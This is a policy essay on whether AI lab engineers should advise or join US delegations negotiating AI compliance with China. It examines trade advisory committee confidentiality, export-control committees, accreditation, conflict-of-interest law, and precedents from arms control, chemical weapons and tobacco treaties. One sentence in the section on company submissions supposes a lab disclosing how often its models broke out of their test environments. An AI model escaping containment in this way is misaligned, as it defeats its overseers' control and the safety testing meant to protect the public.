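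After each meeting, the federal officer writes detailed minutes, which stay closed, and an unclassified summary that the public can request. The summary lists who attended and which subjects they advised on, but not what they advised. A company without a seat could learn that its competitor attended a discussion of export limits, but not which limit the competitor recommended.

The manual has separate rules for classified and trade-sensitive papers. Trade-sensitive information is unclassified, but officials judge that its release would harm US trade policy aims. A fallback tariff offer might be an example.

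Members could read classified papers only on government premises. They could not receive them by mail or take them out of the meeting room, and the federal officer was supposed to remind them not to take notes during classified discussions. Commerce kept papers for inspection at its Washington offices, where the committees' reading room was open from nine to four. An engineer from San Francisco might therefore have had to fly to Washington, at the lab's expense, to read a short paper.

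Officials could send trade-sensitive papers to members or post them on a password-protected website. Members could comment on a draft there but could not download, print or share it with outsiders. USTR recorded who logged in and which documents they opened. Those records would help an investigator trace a leaked draft but would not show that a member had described the draft to a manager.

### Asking colleagues hypothetical questions

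An executive on a committee will often need help from someone who knows the technology better. Congress anticipated this and required confidentiality rules that permit, as far as feasible, "meaningful consultations" with affected people.

The manual allows members to consult colleagues and others in the industry, but they may not reveal classified information to anyone without the right clearance. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to criminal charges and the loss of the member's seat. Members must also protect trade-sensitive information, but they may discuss the subject in general terms. The manual recommends avoiding specifics, broadening the question beyond the issue under negotiation and posing it as a hypothetical.

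Suppose the United States is considering a limit on the computing power that a lab may use in a single training run. The adviser could ask the lab's head of infrastructure how an engineer would count the computing power if a run stopped and resumed in another data centre, but not whether the company could accept the proposed limit. The adviser could mix the permitted question with general ones about record-keeping. The answers might help the negotiators avoid drafting a limit that a lab could evade by pausing its runs.

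Asking colleagues hypothetical questions works better in a large industry, where a vague question could relate to many policies. At a lab, colleagues would know that the adviser sat on the committee and would have read about the talks with China. Three hypothetical questions about counting computing power might reveal most of what the government wanted to hide. The adviser could disguise the subject further, but the answers would be less useful.

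### What companies tell the government

Companies also give negotiators confidential information, such as production capacity, labour costs or the likely effect of a proposed term on their finances. The statute divides these submissions into two classes.

Trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial and financial information may go to officials whom USTR designates and to designated members of Congress and their staff, but not to fellow advisers. Other confidential submissions, including the committees' own advice, may also go to the appropriate advisory committee on request. If a lab told negotiators how often its models had broken out of their test environments, it would want officials to put that information in the first category, because otherwise a competitor's representative might read it.

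A company can mark a submission as confidential, but under the manual the government decides which class it belongs to. The manual uses the Freedom of Information Act test, which it describes as whether disclosure would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. That description is out of date, because in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019) the Supreme Court rejected a requirement to show substantial competitive harm and looked instead at whether the owner actually keeps the information private. Labs keep most of their test results private, so the newer test should help them.

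Officials may also combine companies' figures and show the totals to a committee if nobody could trace a figure to a particular company. This is fairly easy with hundreds of small manufacturers. But with four or five leading labs, a committee member who knew one lab's figure could subtract it from the total and start guessing the others'.

Membership gives no exemption from antitrust law. The agencies also see no special antitrust risk in membership, because exchanging information raises the same problems there as in ordinary business. Two labs may therefore advise the government on the same proposed limit, but may not use the meeting to agree on prices or divide up customers.

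### The dispute over lobbyists

In June 2010, President Obama directed agencies not to appoint registered federal lobbyists to advisory committees, arguing that lobbyists already had too much influence in Washington and crowded out ordinary citizens.

Six lobbyists who wanted to serve on the industry trade committees sued over the ban on lobbyists as members. They argued that the government was denying them a valuable appointment because they had used their First Amendment right to petition it. A district court dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington revived it in Autor v. Pritzker in January 2014. The judges held that the lobbyists had a plausible claim, since the government generally may not deny someone a benefit for exercising a constitutional right, even when nobody is entitled to the benefit. They left the ban in place and sent the case back for the lower court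 to weigh the government's reasons, including how excluding lobbyists from committees full of large companies' representatives would protect ordinary Americans' voices.

In August 2014, before the courts reached a final decision, the Office of Management and Budget limited the ban on lobbyists to people who serve in an individual capacity and are expected to give their own independent judgment. Lobbyists could again serve as representative members. The distinction seems to have survived, because NIST (2025), the US standards institute, excluded registered lobbyists from its committees only when they served "in an individual capacity".

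The distinction is reasonable, because everybody expects a representative member to be partisan. But a lab may send its registered lobbyist to a trade committee, and a lobbyist usually knows less about model training than an engineer and is better at presenting the company's case. Officials who want technical help would need to make expertise a condition of the seat.

### Export-control advisers with higher clearances

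The Commerce Department has another group of industry advisers, who help it decide which technologies need export controls. They serve on terms closer to what an AI delegation would need. The *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists AI, advanced computing and quantum technology among the committee's fields. Members from outside the government are representative members, as on the trade committees.

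Members need much higher clearances, though. Each must hold or obtain a Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence, or a Q clearance from the Energy Department. While waiting, they may take part in work that their current clearance covers. All must sign a nondisclosure agreement for sensitive unclassified information. On paper, then, a company's representative can see highly classified material without being subject to the conflict-of-interest laws for government employees. An AI panel could combine those clearances with the trade committees' duty to advise during negotiations.

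Companies may also be able to request a committee of their own. The regulation in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* lets producers do so if their technology is under export control or officials are considering controlling it on national security grounds. Commerce is supposed to agree if a substantial part of the industry wants the committee and the technical questions are difficult. Three producers with 30 percent of US output by value count as a substantial part, and the leading labs could probably meet that threshold. But the regulation is based on a 1979 law that Congress largely repealed in 2018, so a lab would be unwise to rely on it.

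These committees have become much less open since 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*, public sessions that had lasted hours as recently as June shrank to less than a minute at five successive meetings. On 9 September, the public session of the committee on regulations and procedures took 36 seconds. Members of the public were on muted lines and could not speak.

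People who followed the committees traced the change to that committee's June meeting, where an official mentioned in open session that BIS was working on a rule for subsidiaries of companies on its trade blacklist. BIS then told some members that it would limit most public sessions to 15 minutes. The emerging technology committee's meeting on 2 June 2026 was open to the public for about 15 minutes and closed for up to six and a half hours. BIS (2026) gave two legal grounds for the closure, the protection of trade secrets and the harm from revealing planned agency action too early.

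Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily that open sessions had let staff hear the views of companies without a seat. Another former official remembered good suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, was less sure the sessions were useful, because senior officials rarely came and she never heard back about her comments. She would have welcomed closed sessions with decision-makers but did not expect them. Most of these critics work for or alongside exporters, so they have their own reasons to want access, but they are right that an official who hears only from members has fewer chances to learn when they are wrong.

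By November 2026, BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* listed only two committees and no upcoming meetings, and the committee on regulations and procedures was no longer on the list. BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* marked the second committee's membership as "coming soon." Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes the department as concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. But a bill in Congress would require committees on eight subjects, including computing and AI, according to Congress Docket's *Export control technical advisory committees*. Without such a requirement, a cleared panel depends heavily on officials' willingness to use it.

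### Too far from the table

The Treasury leads the American side of the China talks, but under the manual it could not ask a trade committee directly for written advice. The committees address their advice to the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative (USTR), who decide whether to pass it on. However, the statute names the Treasury among the departments that may organise a committee with USTR, so the two could set one up for AI.

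Such a committee would still be slow. Members get at least three weeks' notice of a meeting, and normally six to eight. The federal officer is supposed to ask USTR 15 days ahead to close the meeting, and the agenda may not change once USTR agrees. USTR can waive the 15-day rule in special cases, and officials can brief members by telephone when an issue is moving fast. The statute also allows members, instead of advising from home, to attend international meetings as advisers to a delegation if its head agrees, although they "may not speak or negotiate for the United States".

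Suppose that at 11 a.m. in Geneva, a Chinese official says that the logs of a suspicious training run no longer exist because the software deletes them after three days, as is normal at any lab. The American negotiator has to accept this, challenge it or change the subject. An adviser in California might know at once that labs keep such logs for months, but it is 2 a.m. there, and the negotiator cannot repeat what the official said over an ordinary phone line.

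## The case for putting company experts on the delegation

The main argument for naming company experts to the delegation is that they can answer at once. An engineer sitting behind the negotiator in Geneva could have answered the claim about the logs with a one-line note.

People in telecommunications have the most experience with this arrangement. Every three or four years, nearly 200 governments hold a World Radiocommunication Conference to revise the treaty that governs radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It usually lasts four weeks, and many negotiations run at once. Grace Koh, who led the American delegation to the 2019 conference, told a Senate subcommittee that delegations typically rely on engineers and other specialists to lead the detailed talks (Koh, 2026, *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*). Her delegation had 167 members from federal agencies and the private sector. China's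 had 183, perhaps the first time it was larger than the American one.

Koh does not want company engineers to negotiate. In the working sessions, government delegates spoke for the United States, while private members gave advice and technical support. She says that a technical study requires different skills from negotiating a treaty. An engineer may know why two radio systems interfere with each other and still be a poor judge of when to say so. Koh now works for Ciena, a maker of network equipment, but she testified in a personal capacity and said that Ciena has no significant stake in the next conference, so she has less reason than most industry witnesses to want companies on the delegation.

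Companies have asked for a larger role on American delegations. Drazenovich (2005) reviewed American preparations for these conferences in *World Radiocommunication Conferences*, written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's radio spectrum. An industry group, the United States International Telecommunication Union Association, told NTIA that federal agencies had too few qualified staff and were training too few people to replace those who retired. Winstar Communications wanted companies to join the "core delegation", a small group that begins work before the full delegation exists. NTIA replied that this would raise legal problems, because the core delegation consists entirely of government employees.

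The evidence for a shortage of official experts was mixed. Winstar itself said that the agencies typically had the right expertise in the areas it cared about most. NASA thought NTIA was reasonably staffed, but not overstaffed. The industry group gave the bleakest account, and it also wanted a private-sector representative attached to the core delegation.

Company experts may also be persuasive. *Nokia, Qualcomm kicked off U.S. delegation on telecom* (RCR Wireless News, 2005) describes the White House's removal of delegates over political donations. In it, Scott Harris, a communications lawyer who had run the international bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argued that private members' expertise helps them convince other countries to accept American views. William Plummer of Nokia described the job more modestly, as supporting government negotiators "on agreed-upon U.S.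 positions". Nokia is Finnish, so having a foreign parent company did not necessarily keep American staff off a delegation.

Private members also provide continuity. The American head of delegation is usually new to each conference and holds the rank of ambassador for only about six months, while other countries often send the same senior officials every time. Drazenovich credits career officials and private participants with maintaining personal relationships between conferences.

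### Who gets accredited

A person needs accreditation to join a delegation formally, and the State Department grants it for large international conferences. The Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) adopted rules that State had circulated the previous November. State thought that American delegations had grown too large, so it required that each delegate "must be indispensable to the negotiating process" or to whatever else the meeting was for.

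Almost every candidate had to be able to cover several parts of the subject. A lab engineer who knew only how one company isolates its models during testing might not qualify, while one who had worked on training runs, data centres and safety tests would have a better chance. Candidates did not earn a seat through high rank, their agency's prestige, the training they might get from attending, or helping to write the delegation's instructions.

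Under the policy, an accredited delegate represents the United States, not an agency or employer. Trade committee members, by contrast, speak for their sponsors. The same engineer could speak for a lab at a trade committee one day and represent the country at a conference the next, with the same salary and shares. The policy requires the engineer to serve the country's interests at the conference, but it does not address the shares.

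Under the policy, companies were also expected to give nearly all their input before the delegation left the country. In telecommunications, they can do so through a State Department advisory committee, which normally has one member per company. NTIA notes that State may reject the committee's advice. So a company that only wants the government to hear its opinion has no claim to a seat on the delegation.

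Only the State Department can accredit members of a delegation, and heads of delegation must report private Americans who try to attach themselves to it. But the policy covers only meetings of three or more parties, so it would not apply to talks between the United States and China. The Treasury could choose its own technical advisers for those talks, and might still find the indispensability test useful for turning down executives.

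Accreditation also affects when private members can learn the government's strategy. According to Drazenovich, State held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to any meeting with private participants until the delegation was accredited. Officials could not discuss fallback positions in the open, so they first prepared factual papers with the private members and added the fallbacks later. NASA objected that the lack of accreditation should not keep interested parties out of strategy work. The delegation to the 2003 conference operated for only three months before it began, and NTIA wanted future delegations accredited four to six months before their conferences.

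An AI incident would not allow months of preparation. A government that expected to need lab engineers would have to choose them in advance and then confirm their places within days. If the evidence was classified, it would also have to clear them separately, since accreditation does not give them access to it.

### How many company people went

The Department of State published guidelines on private members of delegations in the Federal Register on 23 March 1979. Article III(c) of the guidelines requires the department to publish lists of the accredited delegations that included them. *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1994) covers June 1992 to December 1993, and the department's 1996 notice of the same title covers 1995. Both give names, employers and roles, so readers can count the private members who went.

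| Meeting | Delegation | Private members | Head of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American telecommunications committees, Mexico City, August 1992 | 21 | 15 | State Department official |
| International Atomic Energy Agency General Conference, Vienna, September 1992 | 27 | 1 | Ambassador |
| Telephone standards, Study Group XI, Geneva, September–October 1992 | 9 | 6 | Director of an industry association |
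| Telecommunications standards advisory group, Geneva, January 1995 | 15 | 11 | State Department official |
| Transmission equipment, Study Group 15, Geneva, February 1995 | 10 | 7 | State Department official |

Private members were the majority at all four telecommunications meetings, even though the policy was that companies should give their views before the delegation left. Many were engineers from firms such as AT&T, MCI and Corning. The head of the Study Group XI delegation also came from outside the government, and his alternate was a State Department engineer.

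These figures don't describe delegations in general, because the notices list only those with private members. They also come from meetings that set technical standards, where much of the negotiation is about engineering. The one private member at the atomic energy conference came from a Washington law firm. That conference dealt with an agency that inspects nuclear facilities, so it is probably a better guide to how the US government would staff talks on a verified AI agreement.

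Company experts have also advised delegations negotiating over commodities. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported in *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978) that government employees led these delegations and that private advisers, almost all from industry, had performed an important service. Telecommunications had an extra reason to rely on companies because, as GAO noted, it had no public operator, whereas the Postal Service both ran the postal network and led the American postal delegation.

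Congress has sometimes decided by statute who should represent the country. Under *16 USC 3602*, on salmon conservation, two of the three American commissioners must come from outside the federal government, but *16 USC 972a*, on a council for tuna fishing, requires the American representative to be a government officer or employee. Congress could do either for an AI compliance commission.

Travel costs need not be an obstacle, because the U.S. Code's *Participation in international activities; restriction; expenses* lets the State Department cover the travel of unpaid advisers. A lab engineer could therefore travel at public expense, unlike a member of a trade committee.

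### When a company employee speaks for the country

A private member of the delegation who advises an official can keep the legal status of an outsider, but probably loses it by speaking for the United States. In a 1963 memorandum on conflicts of interest, President Kennedy said that an adviser who acts as a spokesman for the United States at an international conference is acting as a government officer or employee. An engineer in that position would come under the criminal conflict-of-interest laws, including section 208.

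Congress removed this obstacle for telecommunications. Section 120 of the *Department of State Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1982 and 1983* (1982), Public Law 97-241, exempts certain private members from four sections of title 18 of the US Code. Besides section 208, these are section 203, which restricts pay for representing others before the government; section 205, which restricts acting as their agent in such matters; and section 207, which limits what people may do after leaving government service.

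Several conditions apply. The private member must be specifically designated to speak for the United States, or otherwise represent its interests, on a particular matter. The Secretary of State or a designee must certify that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified to do so and that the choice serves the national interest. The private member must also have filed with State the financial disclosure report that special government employees submit.

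In the certificate, State compares the private member only with the government employees on the delegation. If the best official in the field is not on the delegation, State can truthfully certify that a company engineer is better qualified than any government employee who is. A careful department would look for that official first, but section 120 does not require it to.

It also does not require the engineer to sell shares or stay silent on matters that affect the employer. Officials would know about the financial interest and could take it into account when weighing the engineer's advice, but the other delegations might not know about it. This may matter little in a standards group, where everyone can see that the speaker works for AT&T. In a closed compliance session, though, the other side might reasonably ask whether the engineer was speaking for the American government or for an American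 lab.

The exemption covers conferences of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), meetings of its technical committees, and other telecommunications meetings that the State Department designates. Section 120 still appears in the U.S. Code as a note to section 203. There seems to be no equivalent exemption for arms control or AI, and the State Department could hardly describe talks about training runs as a telecommunications meeting.

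Without a new law, the simplest course for an AI delegation is to have the engineer advise and an official speak, as with advisers under trade law. The government could instead appoint the engineer as a special government employee and seek a waiver under section 208, but the other three laws would still apply.

### Votkinsk and the chemical weapons talks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. Final assembly of the SS-20 had taken place at a plant in Votkinsk, which went on making the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside, so a closed canister leaving the plant could have held either.

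The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the plant for as long as 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans began work in July 1988 and stayed under this treaty until May 2001. A few were officers of the On-Site Inspection Agency, a new body in the Defense Department. Most of the others worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services Company.

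The contractor staff measured vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to carry a missile, ran the monitoring equipment and, from 1990, used an X-ray system to look inside the canisters. Inspectors could also have a canister opened, at most eight times a year. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, they could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission, even after the assignment ended.

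The company staff did not decide whether the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty. An agency officer commanded the site, and disputes went to the two governments. In March 1990, Soviet staff moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the governments had to resolve the matter. Government delegations dealt with such questions in the treaty's compliance commission, the Special Verification Commission.

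Votkinsk shows that a government can use company employees for sensitive treaty work for many years under a strict duty of silence. But the Hughes staff were watching a Soviet factory, whereas a lab engineer who helped judge a limit on training runs would be applying a rule that also bound their own company, and might know the people whose work it restricted.

Companies had something to lose in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans weapons whose ingredients are also used to make products such as plastics and pesticides, so its negotiators needed to know which chemicals a factory would have to declare, in what quantities, and how an inspector could look around without learning a valuable process. Governments finished the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in September 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

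The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised US officials for more than a decade. Industry experts from several countries also met delegations in Geneva. In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for company representatives and more than 60 governments. Chemical companies let officials practise inspections at working plants, which gave negotiators evidence about what an inspection would disrupt and might reveal. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

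Governments did the negotiating. Companies advised, hosted trial inspections and later received real inspectors, but they had no vote on the text. A lab could give much of the same help before a session, for example by letting officials rehearse an inspection of a training run and see which records remain afterward.

Neither case is a direct precedent for having a company employee with a stake in the outcome sit in a closed compliance session. Telecommunications delegations have included such employees for decades, but much of their preparation is public. Koh describes open advisory meetings and published documents, with outside input ending only in the final year.

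### What a clearance leaves open

A clearance lets an engineer receive American secrets but does not authorize the engineer to share them with the other delegation, even when doing so would win the argument.

Suppose an American satellite has photographed the cooling equipment at a Chinese data centre, and the pictures suggest that a training run lasted six weeks, but the Chinese delegation says it lasted two. The engineer has seen the pictures and knows that the cooling load does not fit the Chinese account, but saying so might reveal what the satellite can see.

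Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets an agency give a foreign government another agency's classified information only if the originating agency agrees, or if the law, the order and its directives, or the president allows it. The government has a separate disclosure policy for military secrets, and officials who approve their release. So the head of the delegation may lack the authority to use the satellite evidence, and the engineer certainly lacks it. Officials would have to settle beforehand what the delegation may say, perhaps only that the United States has reason to doubt the two-week figure.

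Export controls can also apply to unclassified answers. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an engineer can export controlled technology by explaining it to a foreign person, whether the conversation is in Geneva, Shanghai or Washington. Koh raises this problem for the 2027 radio conference, which China will host in Shanghai. Many American delegates will come from companies that make advanced communications equipment, and she wants them to have guidance on export controls before they go.

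Not every technical remark counts as an export under the rules, which generally exclude published information. Telling a Chinese official that labs usually keep logs for months would probably reveal nothing controlled, but explaining how to reconstruct a deleted log from traffic between thousands of advanced chips might reveal something that is. The engineer could move from the first answer to the second in two minutes, especially if the Chinese engineer across the table asked good questions. Being on the delegation does not in itself license the engineer to share controlled information. An exception for government business might apply, but somebody has to check before the session.

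The engineer must also keep the lab's secrets. An official can authorise the release of a government secret but cannot waive the lab's right to protect its own. The engineer may therefore also need the American lab's permission to answer truthfully about how it stores its logs, and the lab will want to know why the government is asking.

Statements by the Chinese delegates also need protection. Executive Order 13526 covers information that a foreign government provides in the expectation that the United States will keep it, or its source, confidential. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure harms national security. American agencies must protect the information at least as well as the government that supplied it requires. Where a lighter standard meets that requirement, they may let a person with a need to know see the information without a clearance.

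That last rule could help an AI delegation. Officials might be able to tell an uncleared engineer what the Chinese said about their logs, as long as China required only modest protection for the information. The two governments should agree at the start on what protection they expect, because it may differ between a remark over lunch and a formal statement in a closed session.

### From instructions to debriefing

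No single published procedure covers a company engineer from the first briefing to the last, but the rules suggest a workable order.

Before departure, the head of delegation gives the engineer written instructions listing the subjects on which the government wants help. Officials with authority over disclosure and export controls review the likely questions and approve what the engineer may say about each. The lab separately agrees to any use of its secrets. The engineer gets only the parts of the negotiating plan that the task requires. Koh recommends that security training start soon after the delegation forms, and that delegates meeting in Shanghai assume somebody is monitoring their phones and laptops.

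In the meeting, an official speaks first. When the Chinese delegate says that the logs vanished after three days, the engineer passes the official a note saying that three days is unusually short and suggesting a question about whether the system that scheduled the run kept its own records. The official can ask this without saying where the question came from. If the head of delegation wants the engineer to answer a question aloud, the engineer keeps to the approved points. When a follow-up goes beyond them, the Americans ask for a break and talk somewhere secure. For a conference in Shanghai, Koh suggests the American consulate.

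A government note-taker keeps the official record and marks what each side offered in confidence. The engineer takes notes on government paper and hands them in at the end of the session. The engineer does not bring the lab's laptop, because searchable notes on a company machine would be hard to retrieve and easy to copy.

Officials should debrief the engineer the same day, while people still remember who said what. They record everything the engineer told the other side and correct any mistake before the next session. They also ask whether anyone approached the engineer outside the room, repeat the duty of secrecy, and provide an approved account of the trip for colleagues. The head of delegation can send home anyone who breaks the rules, and Koh thinks leaders should be prepared to do so. Even an engineer who follows every rule will return to the lab knowing which Chinese answers the Americans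 did not believe.

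## The case for keeping company employees off the delegation

A government can keep the answers from influencing decisions at the lab by never letting the engineer hear them. An engineer who signs a nondisclosure agreement will still remember what was said, and an investigator would struggle to prove that the memory had influenced a decision.

A company employee also has two sets of superiors. A minister can order an official to drop an argument and remove one who refuses. An engineer on loan from a lab still has a manager there who decides their pay and promotion. If the delegation accepts a limit that sets the lab back a year, the engineer will have to return to working with the people whose project it stopped.

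A ban is also easier to check than a confidentiality duty, because officials can find out who is on a company's payroll but rarely what an engineer told a manager privately. It also protects employees from suspicion. If a company drops a project a month after a closed session, nobody can accuse an engineer who wasn't there of leaking what was said.

### The tobacco treaty's rule

The clearest rule of this kind is in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines for applying the article, which appear in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013).

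Under Recommendation 4.9, parties "should not nominate any person employed by the tobacco industry", or by an organisation that works to further its interests, to delegations to the treaty's conference or its other bodies. Recommendation 4.8 applies the same restriction to government committees and advisory groups that set tobacco policy, so a cigarette company could not have the equivalent of a seat on an American trade committee. Recommendation 8.3 applies the delegation rule to state-owned tobacco companies.

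The guidelines base these measures on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They cite a World Health Assembly resolution that found, based on the companies' own documents, that the industry had worked for years to subvert governments and the WHO.

Article 5.3 is binding, but the guidelines only encourage parties to follow them as far as national law allows. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it, so neither the article nor the guidelines apply to American delegations.

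Evidence on compliance is patchy, and much of it comes from campaigners against the industry. For the sixth conference, in 2014, the WHO FCTC secretariat reported on 18 parties that had answered optional questions. More than half said they kept industry employees off their delegations, but the secretariat warned that the sample was not representative. Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021) says parties agreed to declare, when naming delegates, that they had observed Article 5.3. Each party may choose the form of its declaration.

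The problem persisted into the November 2025 conference in Geneva. SEATCA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* quotes Andrew Black, the acting head of the secretariat, who warned before the conference of "outright attempts to manipulate delegations" by the industry. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, quotes Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies, who called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control". Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) found that 46 countries had got worse at resisting the industry and 34 had improved, but its scores also cover donations, tax benefits and other matters.

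Several governments brought the industry's views to Geneva without bringing its employees. Before the conference, the Honduran foreign ministry met British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and one of Philip Morris's subsidiaries to coordinate the country's position, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Brazilian tobacco groups failed to get into the sessions in Geneva and instead met Brazil's representative to the UN there several times. The Philippines went further, with a delegation made up mostly of officials sympathetic to the industry, according to Cruz (2025), *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*. Documents in The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025) show that senior Filipino officials had already tried to protect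 the industry's economic interests at an earlier conference.

Banning company employees from the delegation is fairly good at keeping secrets from companies, because employees who are not in the room do not hear what is said there. It does much less to prevent slanted advice, since an official can still make a company's argument.

### How far the tobacco rule fits AI

Tobacco companies sell the product whose use the treaty is meant to reduce, but an AI lab's interests are more mixed. It might welcome a warning channel for incidents, or a training limit that binds a competitor, and still oppose an inspection of its own data centres. Governments have not declared an irreconcilable conflict with AI companies, and most want the industry to grow.

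A bigger difference between tobacco companies and AI labs is outsiders' access to evidence. Researchers can buy cigarettes, analyse the smoke and track smokers' health without a tobacco company's help, but the record of how a lab trained a model usually exists only on machines the lab owns or rents.

Under the tobacco guidelines, governments can still get information from the industry. They should deal with companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, but should also require companies to report regularly on production, marketing and lobbying, and penalise false or misleading answers. A footnote protects trade secrets. Companies therefore supply evidence but do not help decide what to do with it.

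An AI delegation could work the same way. In the hospital example, officials would question the American lab's engineers in Washington, obtain the logs and send their own experts to the meeting with the Chinese. The government needs the power to demand records and punish lies to do this. As long as safety testing in the United States is voluntary, a lab that officials kept off the delegation could become less helpful. The guidelines also favour public contact with the industry wherever possible, but this would be unworkable if the questions arose in a closed session.

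A narrower, seemingly fairer ban would cover only the staff of the company whose model is under discussion. The remaining experts would mostly work for that company's rivals, who would gain the most from hearing how its model failed. Because there are only a few leading labs, a government that takes this danger seriously ends up excluding all of their employees.

### Who could take the engineer's place

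The delegation would still need someone who can judge technical answers. A government could send its own scientists or staff from a national laboratory. It could also hire an industry specialist as a special government employee, borrow one through an exchange programme, or give one a part-time commission in the military reserve. The table shows how the American arrangements work, starting with the people least connected to the companies.

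| Substitute | Who pays | Shares and options | Conflict rules | Return to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or national laboratory scientist | The government, or the contractor that runs the laboratory | Federal staff sell, stay out of the matter or get a waiver; laboratory staff follow the contractor's rules | Section 208 for federal staff; usually the laboratory's contract for others | Has no company job |
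| Special government employee | The government may pay, and the company may keep paying | Can keep them with a waiver | Section 208 and most other conflict laws | Need not leave |
| Exchange participant | The company | No automatic duty to sell, but section 208 applies | Section 208 and others, but no longer the post-employment law, section 207 | At the end of the assignment, normally within two years |
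| Reserve officer | The Army for days served, the company for the rest | Can keep them, but must stay out of matters that affect them | Military ethics rules, financial disclosure and legal review of each task | Need not leave |

### National laboratory scientists

American delegations have used laboratory scientists since the first serious talks on nuclear testing. In July and August 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out whether a network of monitoring stations could detect secret tests. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, was one of the three members of the American panel. The panel's chairman, James Fisk, came from a company, Bell Telephone Laboratories, so even then the government did not strictly exclude company employees.

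Laboratory staff played a larger part in the talks of the late 1980s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Much of the dispute was about how to estimate an explosion's power from distant tremors, because the same bomb produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others.

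Los Alamos had developed a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians put a cable down a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Scientists can calculate the bomb's power from the speed of the shock wave.

The two governments opened the Nuclear Testing Talks in Geneva in November 1987 and agreed to try their measurement methods on each other's tests. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one the following month at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. C. Paul Robinson, who became head of the American delegation that year, had been a physicist at Los Alamos. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect in December.

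The Energy Department's laboratories also supported the negotiations that led to an interim nuclear agreement with Iran in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015. Their scientists calculated how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb under different limits on its centrifuges and stockpile. The United States wanted that time to be at least a year. The scientists also studied how to redesign the reactor at Arak so it would produce much less plutonium suitable for weapons. In February 2015 the Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, joined the talks opposite Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The delegation could send technical questions to cleared people at home over secure lines, and none of those people worked for a company that the agreement would restrict.

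But public scientists can have interests of their own. In 1978, while President Carter was seeking a complete ban on nuclear tests, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that the United States had to keep testing to be sure its weapons worked. They may have been right, but a ban would also have ended much of their laboratories' work.

Contractors run the national laboratories for the government, so most laboratory scientists are not federal employees and Section 208 does not automatically cover them. It does cover them if an agency borrows them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law on temporary assignments that treats them as federal employees for conflict-of-interest purposes.

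### A special government employee with a waiver

Special government employees can keep substantial outside business. One such employee, the venture capitalist David Sacks, remained a general partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, throughout his time as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His government work included diplomacy. Combs (2025) reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon meets top White House crypto and AI adviser David Sacks* that Sacks discussed AI with the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

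The White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency matters in March 2025. Its terms are set out in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the arrangement, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published that May. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in digital-asset companies, which made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments. The White House accepted that his work could change the value of the stakes but judged them "not so substantial" that they would affect his integrity. It had to consult the Office of Government Ethics but made the decision itself.

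This kind of percentage test favours rich people with varied investments. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in a lab's shares and little else. That sum is tiny beside Sacks's fortune, but it is nearly everything the engineer owns, so it gives the engineer a much stronger reason to protect the lab than it would give Sacks. An official who applied the White House's reasoning should refuse the engineer a waiver.

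Sacks also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, said his "sham ethics waivers" lacked rigorous and objective analysis.

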